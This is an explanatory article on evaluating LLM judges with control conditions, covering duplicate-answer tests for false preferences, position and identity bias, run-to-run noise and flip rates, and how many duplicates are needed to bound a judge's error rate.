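# Control conditions in LLM-as-judge evaluations: identical responses, identical scores and the detection of judge bias

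## How a language model grades answers, and what a control is

In an LLM-as-judge evaluation, one large language model (LLM) grades answers that other AI systems have written. The grading model, called the judge, replaces a human rater or an answer key. Researchers use this method mainly for open-ended tasks, such as drafting a letter or explaining inflation, where many different answers can be good and no program can check them against one correct string. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed was the first systematic study of the method. They wanted an alternative to human evaluation because it is "exceptionally slow and costly". Developers have since also used judges to supply training feedback and to guide a model's reasoning, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues,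 2024).

A judge's scores can be wrong, and control conditions help detect these errors. The evaluator gives the judge responses that are identical, or matched in content, and checks whether their scores differ. A systematic difference must come from the judge or its setup, because the responses have the same content.

### From question to verdict

Suppose a developer wants to use 400 questions to test which of two models, X and Y, gives better answers. Each model answers every question. A script then pastes each question and its two responses into the judge prompt, a fixed template of instructions. Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and to write a short explanation. The judge must finish with a letter in double square brackets: A if the first assistant is better, B if the second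 is, or C for a tie. A program called the parser searches the judge's text for that letter and records it. Aggregation then combines the 400 recorded verdicts into one number.

Parsing problems can ruin an evaluation. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, required verdicts in JSON, a standard machine-readable format. One judge, a compressed copy of a model called Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in formatting marks meant for computer code. This broke the required format, so the researchers declined to certify anything about that judge. A pipeline with looser rules can drop such replies, retry them or count them as ties, and each choice slightly changes the final score. It is worse if the parser silently records A whenever it finds no verdict, because formatting errors then count as wins for whichever model's answer came first. *When the Judge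 Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists parse status and fallback behaviour among the measurable parts of a judge's reliability, along with accuracy and robustness to bias.

So "the judge" has to include more than the model. Usami and colleagues define it as the checkpoint (a saved set of model weights), chat template, grading instructions, decoder settings, parser and serving system together, and they treat a change in any of these as a new judge. This definition is strict, but the evidence favours it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) collects earlier findings that prompt design, rating scale, output format and choice of model all affect the result.

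The choice of judge model alone can affect the results considerably. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not), used three judges to grade the same 28,402 responses under identical instructions. The default judge flagged 42.1% of them for inappropriate agreement, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6%. The measured rate therefore depended partly on the judge, but all three judges rated preferred responses as more agreeable than rejected ones in every dataset.

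### Pairwise comparison, pointwise scoring and ties

Li and colleagues write the general case as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C_i$ are the candidate responses it receives together and $R$ is the result. In a pairwise comparison ($n = 2$), the judge receives X's and Y's answers and picks the better one or, if the prompt allows, declares a tie. In pointwise scoring ($n = 1$), it receives one answer and gives it a number, from 1 to 10 in the MT-Bench prompt.

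Suppose that in the pairwise version X wins 200 of the 400 questions, Y wins 140, and 60 end in a tie. X's win rate then depends on how the developer handles the ties.

| Treatment of the 60 ties | Calculation | Win rate of X |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each side | (200 + 30) / 400 | 57.5% |
| Left out | 200 / 340 | 58.8% |
| No win for X | 200 / 400 | 50.0% |

The first treatment is the most convenient for work with controls because it keeps every question in the count and gives 50% to two models that always tie.

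Ties can also change how good a judge looks. Zheng and colleagues' best-known result, that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, excludes ties. On the MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 matched human experts on 85% of the votes in which both named a winner, where guessing would score 50%. With ties included, agreement was 66%, where guessing would score 33%. Some of those ties were verdicts of "tie". The researchers also recorded a tie when GPT-4's verdict changed after the two answers swapped positions.

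In the pointwise version, the judge scores all 800 answers one at a time and the developer compares the averages, which might be 7.4 for X and 7.1 for Y. A script can convert these scores into pairwise verdicts by checking which answer to each question scored higher. Pointwise scoring also requires fewer judgments when there are many models. With ten models and 400 questions, it takes 4,000 scores, while judging every pair of models takes 18,000 comparisons.

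Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scoring can miss subtle differences between two answers, and that its scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews evidence that pairwise judging agrees better with humans but is influenced more by superficial traits such as verbosity and tone, while pointwise scoring is more vulnerable to adversarial answers, which are written to fool the judge. When a control uses two copies of one answer, a pairwise judge should declare a tie and a pointwise judge should give both copies the same score.

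### Bias and noise

Position bias is a judge's systematic preference for whichever response is in a particular slot. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judges from four families of openly downloadable models pairs of answers in both orders. The verdict reversed for 55.4% of the pairs when the order changed.

Identity bias is a systematic change in score caused by the stated author. For example, the same essay might get an 8 when attributed to a famous model and a 7 when attributed to an unknown one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judge's own or another model's can shift its score in either direction.

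Wording bias is a systematic change in score caused by length, formatting or phrasing that has no bearing on the quality being judged. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), the judges Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers to research questions, while a third, Skywork, hardly did. This observational result suggests wording bias but doesn't prove it, because the longer answers may also have been better.

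Noise is as likely to raise X's win rate as to lower it. Some of it comes from which 400 questions the developer happened to pick. Some is run-to-run noise, which arises because the judge's output can vary even when the request is identical. In the example, X's win rate of 57.5% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 62%. With 1,600 questions and the same proportions, the interval would be half as wide.

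Adding questions does not reduce bias. Suppose X and Y are equally good, X always stands first, and the judge picks the first slot regardless of content on 15% of questions and splits the rest evenly. X's expected win rate is then $0.15 \times 1 + 0.85 \times 0.5 = 0.575$, the same figure that looked like a lead for X. With more questions, the wrong conclusion that X is better would look more certain.

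Repeating the same requests does not help either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 541,000 judgments by 21 models, found that high test–retest reliability often masks severe position bias. For example, a judge that always picks the answer in the first slot is perfectly repeatable.

Evaluators who take precautions against judge bias still have to measure the bias that remains. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of when AI companions should use what they remember about a user, balanced the order of the answers, hid labels that would have revealed their origin and used two judges. It also acknowledges that these steps do not guarantee unbiased judgments, because the procedure under test can change an answer's style in ways a judge happens to favour. Telling the judge to be fair is not enough either. The MT-Bench prompt forbids favouritism by position, length or assistant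 name, but with that prompt GPT-4 still gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of pairs of similar answers when Zheng and colleagues swapped their order.

### Negative and positive controls

Laboratory scientists commonly use two kinds of control. A negative control is a condition in which no effect should appear, and a positive control is one in which a known effect should. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) illustrates both with a search for drugs against biofilm, the protective structure that encases a bacterial community. Alongside the candidate compounds, the experimenters test one sample with no compound, where biofilm should grow unhindered, and one with an antibiotic that reliably stops it. If the untreated sample grows no biofilm, something other than the drugs is preventing growth. If biofilm survives the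 antibiotic, the experiment may be unable to detect a drug that works. Either result casts doubt on all the measurements for the candidates.

Giving a judge two copies of the same answer is a negative control, like the A/A tests that web companies run. In an ordinary A/B test, one random group of users gets the old version of a page and another gets the new one. In an A/A test, both groups get the same page, so any measured difference reflects "chance or bias" (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, 2020). At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 5% of A/A tests should show a significant difference by chance, and a rate well away from that points to a fault in the platform or the statistics. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), an experiment on a content platform, added a group of users who got exactly the same treatment as an existing group,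 and found no significant difference between the two in clicks, dwell time, sharing or retention.

The placebo is probably the most familiar control, but people often respond to it, so Hunter and colleagues do not count it as a condition with zero effect. They describe a brain-stimulation experiment with a sham treatment and a separate group that got no intervention. Some people in the no-intervention group still showed a significant change in the accuracy of their responses, so similar changes in the treated groups might have had little to do with the stimulation.

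A negative control can also keep the object the same and change only what people believe about it. In *Disambiguating authenticity*, a study of how people value products, participants tasted four samples of the same chocolate, each with a different description of its producer. The descriptions seemed to affect how appealing the chocolate tasted, and no participant said they suspected the samples were identical. An evaluator can test a judge in the same way by changing only the author's name on a text.

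In *Negative controls and how to use them*, guidance for epidemiologists, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write that a good negative control must not only lack a real effect but also share the bias structure of the main comparison, so that the same distortions can affect both. They also want researchers to specify in advance what they will consider a null result. To share the bias structure in the comparison of X and Y, the control pairs must use the same kind of questions as the 400 real pairs and go through the same prompt, parser and serving system. Ties on one-line trivia answers would be weak evidence about a judge of long essays. A judge that returns a tie for everything is useless but passes every test with duplicates. Detecting this failure requires a positive control, made up of pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

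### The MT-Bench calibration check

In an early example of the duplicate check, Zheng and colleagues (2023) report in a single sentence that their judges "always return a tie for two identical answers". This was a calibration for a test, in section 3.3, of whether judges reward padding. The test used answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

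That sentence helps interpret the padding result. If the judges could recognise two equal answers as equal, an inability to declare a tie does not explain their preference for the padded version, and the padding becomes the more likely cause. The sentence is weak as a test on its own because it gives no number of pairs and no error rate. The same section also reports that Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases when the two answers were similar but not identical, which is another reason not to rely on it too much.

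Later studies developed this passing check into a test with its own error rate. Usami and colleagues, who cite the MT-Bench check as their starting point, count false preferences, which are verdicts for one side when the two responses are equal in quality. They then calculate an upper bound on the false-preference rate. They found no false preferences in 102 duplicate pairs, which implies a rate of at most 2.9% at 95% confidence under the assumptions of their statistical model.

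## Why identical responses must receive identical scores

A false preference counts as an error only if identical responses should receive identical scores. This requirement applies to the average score over many calls, because a judge's scores can vary a little from call to call. A judge that gives one copy of an answer a 7 and another copy an 8 has not necessarily failed.

### The score equation

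Suppose a judge scores response $x$ to question $t$ under grading criterion $c$. The request also has features that the criterion treats as irrelevant, such as the response's slot or the author's name. If $f$ stands for these features, a simple model of the score is

$$s = q(x, t, c) + b(f) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response for the task, $b(f)$ is how much the irrelevant features raise or lower the score, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that changes from call to call and averages zero.

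Now suppose the judge scores two copies of the same response, one with features $f_1$ and the other with features $f_2$. Both copies have the same quality, so quality drops out of the difference between their average scores:

$$E[s_1] - E[s_2] = b(f_1) - b(f_2)$$

For example, an evaluator could have the judge score an essay 200 times under a famous author's name and 200 times under an unknown one. If the averages are 8.1 and 7.8, the famous name raises the score by about 0.3 points on this essay. The method is attractive because the evaluator does not need to know how good the essay is, whereas most other tests of a judge require somebody to establish the right answer first.

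In the comparison of models X and Y, quality no longer cancels:

$$E[s_X] - E[s_Y] = (q_X - q_Y) + (b(f_X) - b(f_Y))$$

In the earlier example, X averaged 7.4 and Y averaged 7.1. If the judge saw the models' names and X's name raised its score by 0.3 points, the name could account for the whole lead.

A feature distorts the comparison only where it differs between the two models. If a judge adds half a point to every answer with bullet points, the gap between the models won't change if both always use them. Similarly, if each model's answers appear first half the time, the effect of position cancels out of the average gap, although it still adds scatter to the individual verdicts.

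Two identical responses can appear in different positions or under different authors' names, because neither feature is part of the text. Length and formatting are part of the text, so testing their effect requires a matched control and evidence that the two texts are equally good.

The equation also simplifies by treating bias as a fixed amount. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, tested three language models on five datasets and found that the same model could favour the earlier item in one comparison and the later item in another, even within one dataset. An average gap of zero can therefore occur despite biases in opposite directions. These biases may do little harm to a win rate over 400 questions, where the errors tend to cancel, but they matter if the judge has to pick the best answer to one question. The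 variation also limits how far an evaluator can correct the main result by subtracting a measured bias.

### What exactly has to be equal

The score that a judge gives a response is really a probability distribution. Suppose that repeated calls give a certain response an 8 in 70% of cases and a 7 in the other 30%. Two copies of it, scored once each under the same conditions, will get different numbers 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$), although the judge has no bias at all. The exact requirement is that both copies have the same chance of receiving each score $k$:

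$$P(s = k \mid x, f_1) = P(s = k \mid x, f_2) \quad \text{for every } k$$

Comparing averages is a weaker test. An author's name might change a response's scores from an even mix of 7s and 8s to an even mix of 5s and 10s, which leaves the average at 7.5. This wouldn't affect a developer who only compares averages, but one who keeps every answer that scores 9 or more would accept half of the copies with that name and none of the others.

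A judge can also give two responses the same score when its probability distributions over the possible scores differ. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* gives an example of two short stories for which the judge's most likely score is 5, but the probability-weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31. At its lowest-randomness setting, the judge would give both stories a 5. In the study's experiments with a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known preferred answer. Comparing the averages on those tied pairs was 72% accurate, where guessing would be 50% accurate. So a label could shift a judge's distribution considerably without changing the printed score, and an evaluator who has access to the probabilities should compare those too.

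In pairwise comparisons, the requirement depends on whether the prompt allows ties. If the judge must choose between two identical responses, each position should win half the time. If it can declare a tie, it should do so. The tie requirement is stricter than having no position bias, because a judge that ignored the tie option and picked each position half the time would have no position bias but would still report a false preference on every pair. In the main comparison, it would add noise without favouring either model.

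When a judge must choose between two identical responses, swapping them produces exactly the same request, so a deterministic judge will pick the same slot every time it sees that pair. It can treat identical responses equally only across many pairs, by picking the first slot in about half of them.

### Objections to the requirement

Some rubrics have a good reason to consider the author or audience. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a personal statement sounds plausible for a 17-year-old applicant. Changing the stated age to 45 should change the verdict, even if every word of the statement stays the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, deal with such cases by tying the requirement to a criterion. They write it as

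$$J(x, c) = J(Tx, c)$$

for every edit $T$ that leaves the correct verdict under criterion $c$ unchanged. Rewriting a scientific claim in a more neutral register should not affect a verdict on whether the claim exceeds its evidence, but it should affect a verdict on tone.

This answers the objection, but someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because changing two words can alter what a claim covers, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it intact. Chen and colleagues relied on human annotators, with a minimum agreement of 0.75, because using a model to choose the correct verdicts in a test of models would be circular. The evaluator should also decide which features are irrelevant before running the control. Otherwise it is too easy to see a gap between two labels and then decide that the label was relevant.

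It is harder to think of a rubric that makes a response's position relevant. One possible case is a ranked list of search results, where a second copy of a page adds nothing for the reader and could reasonably score lower. That reason doesn't apply when a judge decides which of two answers is better.

Another objection is that identical text is not always an identical response. "Yes, after eight weeks" might be correct for one medical question and dangerous for another. In the equation, quality depends on the question $t$ as well as the text, so both copies must answer the same question with the same context. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that 74% of the variance in one judge's scores lay between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. Missing context causes a similar problem. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari,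 2026), judges graded the second turn of MT-Bench conversations without seeing the first. Some second-turn questions require the model to revise its previous answer, which the judges could not see, so the study reports its main MT-Bench result for the first turn only.

The most serious objection to this requirement is that a useless judge can satisfy it perfectly by calling every comparison a tie or giving every response a 7. Chen and colleagues describe judges with two numbers. Invariance is the probability that a verdict stays the same under an edit that should not matter, and sensitivity is the probability that it changes under an edit that should matter. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither number limits the other, so a judge with a good score on one could have any score on the other.

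Real judges can keep the same verdict when a response has changed in ways that matter. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges in four domains, using edits such as changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins". When they set the judges' thresholds so that invariance was at least 0.90, average invariance was 0.945 but sensitivity was only 0.319, which means the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdicts.

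Landesberg's study shows how a scoring scale can produce a milder version of the constant judge. It examines best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, on a scale from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 distinct values. GPT-5 therefore gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied on only 16.1%. The judge's picks achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

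In one example from the study, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the system has to choose at random, and the expected quality of the chosen answer is about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

The same judge could tell many of these answers apart when it saw them together. On 7,000 matched pairs, switching from pointwise scoring to pairwise comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement that the judge captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. Part of the 61.2% comes from 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. But 3,662 pairs had tied under pointwise scoring even though the reference scores favoured one answer. In pairwise comparison, the judge named a winner in 97.9% of these and was 78.5% accurate. Much of the tying therefore came from the coarse scores rather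 than from the judge being unable to tell the answers apart.

A tie on duplicates is weaker evidence if the judge often declares ties. A judge that ignores the text and declares ties at random 66.5% of the time has a 13% chance of passing five duplicate pairs in a row. If it ties 3.9% of the time, the chance is about one in 11 million. An evaluator who reports that a judge ties on duplicates should therefore also report how often it ties on answers that differ.

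### Where run-to-run noise comes from

The noise term $\varepsilon$ has an obvious source and a less obvious one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every possible token and converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Suppose the model can only write the verdict A or B, and A's number is higher by 1. It will then write A 73% of the time at $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$. Many judges also write an explanation first, so random token choices can affect the verdict well before the model writes it. For example, an early sentence that praises the first answer may make a verdict for that answer more likely.

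Commercial model services can return different text for the same request even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. This happens because computers round when they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A server may add in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these last-digit differences can change the chosen token when the top two candidates are nearly tied.

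Rounding only partly explains the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on the Thinking Machines work, notes that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch of requests. Users often see variation because their request lands in a different batch each time. An evaluator who runs a model on private hardware can control the batching to some extent, but a customer of a shared service usually can't.

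*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number or version of graphics processors can also alter a model's output. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a tiny early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning. This is a concern for evaluators who use reasoning models as judges.

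### Measuring noise with repeated calls

To measure noise, an evaluator sends the same request many times and records how often the verdict changes. If the server stores its first reply and reuses it, the repeats will match even when the judge's verdicts would otherwise vary. Ayyagari did not take steps to prevent such caching and therefore treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, summarises the repeats with a flip rate, which is one minus the share of the most common verdict:

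$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Suppose a judge sees the same pair 50 times and returns A 36 times, B 11 times and a tie 3 times. The most common verdict, A, has a share of 36/50, so the flip rate is 28%. The flip rate can reach 67% with three possible verdicts, but only 50% with two.

Ayyagari uses the same name for a different quantity, the share of all pairs of runs that disagree with each other. The 50 runs in the example form 1,225 pairs, of which 537 disagree, so the rate by this definition is 44%. The two studies' rates therefore can't be compared directly. For a judge that rarely changes its verdict, Ayyagari's figure is roughly twice Yagubyan's.

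Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge a pair of answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. The tasks ranged from coding and mathematics to ethics and role play. Both answers to each task were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The mean flip rate across the two judges was 13.6%, and each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks.

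The mean is a little misleading because the noise varied so much between tasks. The median flip rate was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and on about three tasks in ten the verdict never changed. But on one reasoning task GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56%, so its most common verdict appeared in 22 of 50 trials. On average, a majority vote over 11 trials was enough to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. For the less stable tasks, 15 trials raised that probability only to 90%.

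These figures probably overstate pure noise. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers from trial to trial, so the requests were not all identical, and some of the flips may reflect position bias. A perfectly repeatable judge that always chose the first slot would pick each answer in about half of the trials. The answers were also closely matched, which makes this a hard test, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Judges should be more consistent when one answer is clearly better.

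Ayyagari's study gives cleaner measurements on newer judges. Four models compared answers from ten candidate systems with a fixed reference answer. They repeated each comparison ten times at temperature 0, with the answers always in the same order. The table shows the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, next to Yagubyan's figures.

| Judge | Study | Temperature | What the rate counts | Flip rate |
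|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yagubyan | 1 | Runs that depart from the most common verdict | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yagubyan | 0 | Runs that depart from the most common verdict | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yagubyan | 1 | Runs that depart from the most common verdict | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yagubyan | 0 | Runs that depart from the most common verdict | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ayyagari | 0 | Pairs of runs that disagree | 4.9% |
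| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ayyagari | 0 | Pairs of runs that disagree | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ayyagari | 0 | Pairs of runs that disagree | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ayyagari | 0 | Pairs of runs that disagree | 0.13% |

Setting the temperature to 0 greatly reduced the noise but did not remove it. Newer models are not uniformly steadier, since the rates for Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 differ by a factor of about 40.

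Haiku's figure also depends on the answers it judged. Its rate was 2.9% in a pilot that compared two models from the same Gemini generation on 80 Arena-Hard prompts. The pilot used a different output format, which may explain part of the gap. But the main study compared much newer candidates with GPT-4 answers from 2023 or 2024, and many of those verdicts were probably easy. An evaluator should therefore measure noise on pairs that are about as closely matched as those in the main comparison.

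Noise of this size usually matters more for single verdicts than for averages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top one, top three and top five in the ranking each had the same members in all ten runs. With the noisier Sonnet judges, the membership of the top three or top five changed about half the time between two identical runs.

Noise also determines how large a control has to be. In Yagubyan's pointwise trials, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. If a judge this noisy scores two copies of an answer once each, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.60$, or about 0.85. The mean difference over 100 such pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 0.17 points. A control of this size could detect a label that shifts scores by 0.3 points but would probably miss a shift of 0.1. Scoring a single essay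 thousands of times would also shrink the margin, but the result would apply only to that essay.

### Why a stable judge can still be biased

Repeating a request and comparing two copies measure different parts of the score. When the evaluator repeats exactly the same request, both the quality and the irrelevant features stay the same, so only noise remains:

$$s_1 - s_2 = \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$$

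A bias of any size cancels out when a judge's repeated scores are compared. If a judge adds 2 points for a famous name, it will add them on every call, and the scores will agree with each other. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show whether the judge is fair.

*Reliability without Validity* shows that judges with stable verdicts can still have a large position bias. The researchers ran each judge three to five times at temperature 0 with caching off, and showed it each pair of answers in both orders. They defined position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first slot. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect repetition, and a position bias of 0.192. One slot won about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both slots. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

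Of the 16 judges with both measurements, only these two combined a reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10. This combination is not strange if bias and noise are separate terms, though the study calls it a paradox. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite combination, with the smallest position bias (0.002) but verdicts that changed in about 5% of Ayyagari's run pairs. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

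*Reliability without Validity* recommends checking that position bias is below 0.10 before calling a highly repeatable judge reliable. That threshold seems too generous for any evaluation that presents responses in a fixed order. A bias of 0.10 would give one of two equally good models a 60% win rate, more than the 57.5% that looked like a real lead in the earlier example.

Other reliability statistics also fail to detect judge bias. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of absent claims but wrongly rejected only 0.1% of present ones. Yet a standard measure of internal consistency was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523). Repeated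 calls would not have exposed the leniency either, because they keep the prompt and the judge fixed.

In a forced choice, a strong bias can even make a judge look more stable. Suppose the judge picks the first answer whenever

$$(q_1 - q_2) + b + \varepsilon > 0$$

where $b$ is now the advantage of the first slot. For two copies of the same answer, the quality difference is zero, and the verdict depends only on the slot advantage and the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the results are as follows.

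| Slot advantage, in standard deviations of the noise | First slot wins | Flip rate over many calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The same model helps explain a pattern that Vardasbi and colleagues observed when they repeated each comparison 12 times in each order. For all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, at least one order gave the same verdict all 12 times. They suggest that verdicts are stable when the judge's preferred answer is also in its preferred slot, and may vary when the two conflict. If so, an evaluator who repeats the comparison in only one order may pick the stable order and underestimate the noise.

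The fair judge in the table has the highest flip rate. A noisy judge that must choose between two identical answers should change its verdict about half the time, so a very low flip rate on such a pair is a sign of position bias.

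## Showing the judge two copies of the same answer

In an exact-duplicate control, the judge compares two copies of one text. If the prompt allows ties, any verdict other than a tie is a false preference. Usami and colleagues call these false preferences dark current, after the weak signal that a light sensor produces in darkness. The control takes only one call to the judge per duplicate.

Showing the judge two copies of the same answer works only for pairwise comparison. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives each copy separately, so scoring a text twice measures only run-to-run noise unless the evaluator also changes something around the text, such as the author's name.

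### How to run the control

The developer comparing models X and Y on 400 questions could add duplicates to the evaluation as follows.

1. Pick about 100 of the 800 real answers at random, half from X and half from Y, with the same mix of question types as the main comparison.
2. Put each answer in both slots, under its own question. The copies must match character for character, since a stray space makes them different texts.
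3. Send the duplicates through the same prompt, settings and parser as the real pairs. If the pipeline automatically records a tie for identical strings, switch that rule off, or the control will test the rule instead of the judge.
4. Shuffle the duplicates among the real comparisons.
5. Write down the pass rule before the run. It might require an upper bound below 5% on the false-preference rate and no more than 1% invalid replies.
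6. Count ties, wins for each slot and invalid replies separately, and do not retry the failures.

Step 4 shuffles the duplicates in with the real pairs so that both go through the same changes in the serving system, such as a model update halfway through the run. Usami and colleagues spread both over twelve blocks of time for this reason. The shuffling is not meant to hide the duplicates from the judge, which normally handles each request on its own.

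Invalid replies should be counted separately because they can be mistaken for correct ties. Devstral Small 2 wrapped its replies in code formatting much more often when the answers differed. With one of the two prompts, it did this for 22 of 102 duplicates and 166 of 204 pairs of different answers. If the parser had recorded these unreadable replies as ties, all 22 duplicates would have counted as correct, and the control would not have revealed a fault that affected 81% of the other comparisons. Usami and colleagues excluded any judge with more than 1% invalid replies, including gpt-oss-20b, which gave 33 in 612 but picked the better answer 98% of the time under the same prompt.

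### When the judge has to pick a winner

If a judge prompt does not allow ties, the evaluator checks whether the first slot wins about half of the duplicates. If it wins 230 of 400, its share is 57.5%, three standard errors above 50%. A fair judge would deviate at least this much in only about 0.3% of such runs.

This version needs far more duplicates. The evaluator needs about 780, each with a different text, to have an 80% chance of detecting a judge that picks the first slot 55% of the time.

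A judge that has to choose may also reply that the answers are identical instead of giving a letter. If the parser records A by default, these replies will look like position bias, so the evaluator should read some of the raw output before reporting a bias. Adding a tie option just for the control would avoid the problem, but the control would then test a different judge from the one in the main comparison.

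### How many duplicates are enough

A judge with no false preferences in a small control may still have a false-preference rate well above zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the duplicates are independent, the chance of $n$ ties in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

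| Duplicates, all ties | Upper bound on the false-preference rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 102 | 2.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 485 | 0.6% |

Getting the bound below 5% therefore takes at least 59 clean duplicates. Dividing 3 by the number of duplicates gives a quick estimate of the bound.

An evaluator who tests several judges or prompts needs more duplicates, because every extra test gives a bad judge another chance to pass by luck. Usami and colleagues adjust for this with Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests. When all the tests are clean, each needs 86 duplicates if there are four tests and 94 if there are six. The main studies in their paper used 102 and 96, only a little more than required.

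The calculation is similar when some duplicates fail. In one test by Usami and colleagues, the judge gpt-oss-120b named a winner for two of 102 duplicates, an observed rate of 2.0%. The upper bound is now the rate at which two or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{102}{k} p^k (1-p)^{102-k} = 0.05$$

The solution is 6.0%, so this judge could not be certified as "below 5%". A judge with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would have two or fewer failures about 11% of the time, which is too often to rule that rate out.

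The result does not show that the rate is above 5% either. The corresponding lower bound is about 0.35%, so a true rate of 1% would fit the data as well as 5% does. The test was too small to settle the question. A new run with 300 duplicates and the same 2% failure rate would have an upper bound of about 3.9%, and the judge would pass.

Small controls also fail many acceptable judges. With 102 duplicates, the 5% rule allows one failure, and a judge with a true failure rate of 1% would have more than one about 27% of the time. With 300 duplicates, the rule allows eight failures, so the same judge would almost always pass.

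These formulas assume that every duplicate has the same chance of failing, which may not be true. Of the 102 questions, 17 test whether an answer follows precise instructions, and both of gpt-oss-120b's failures came from those 17. The judge also favoured the first slot both times, but two cases are too few to establish position bias.

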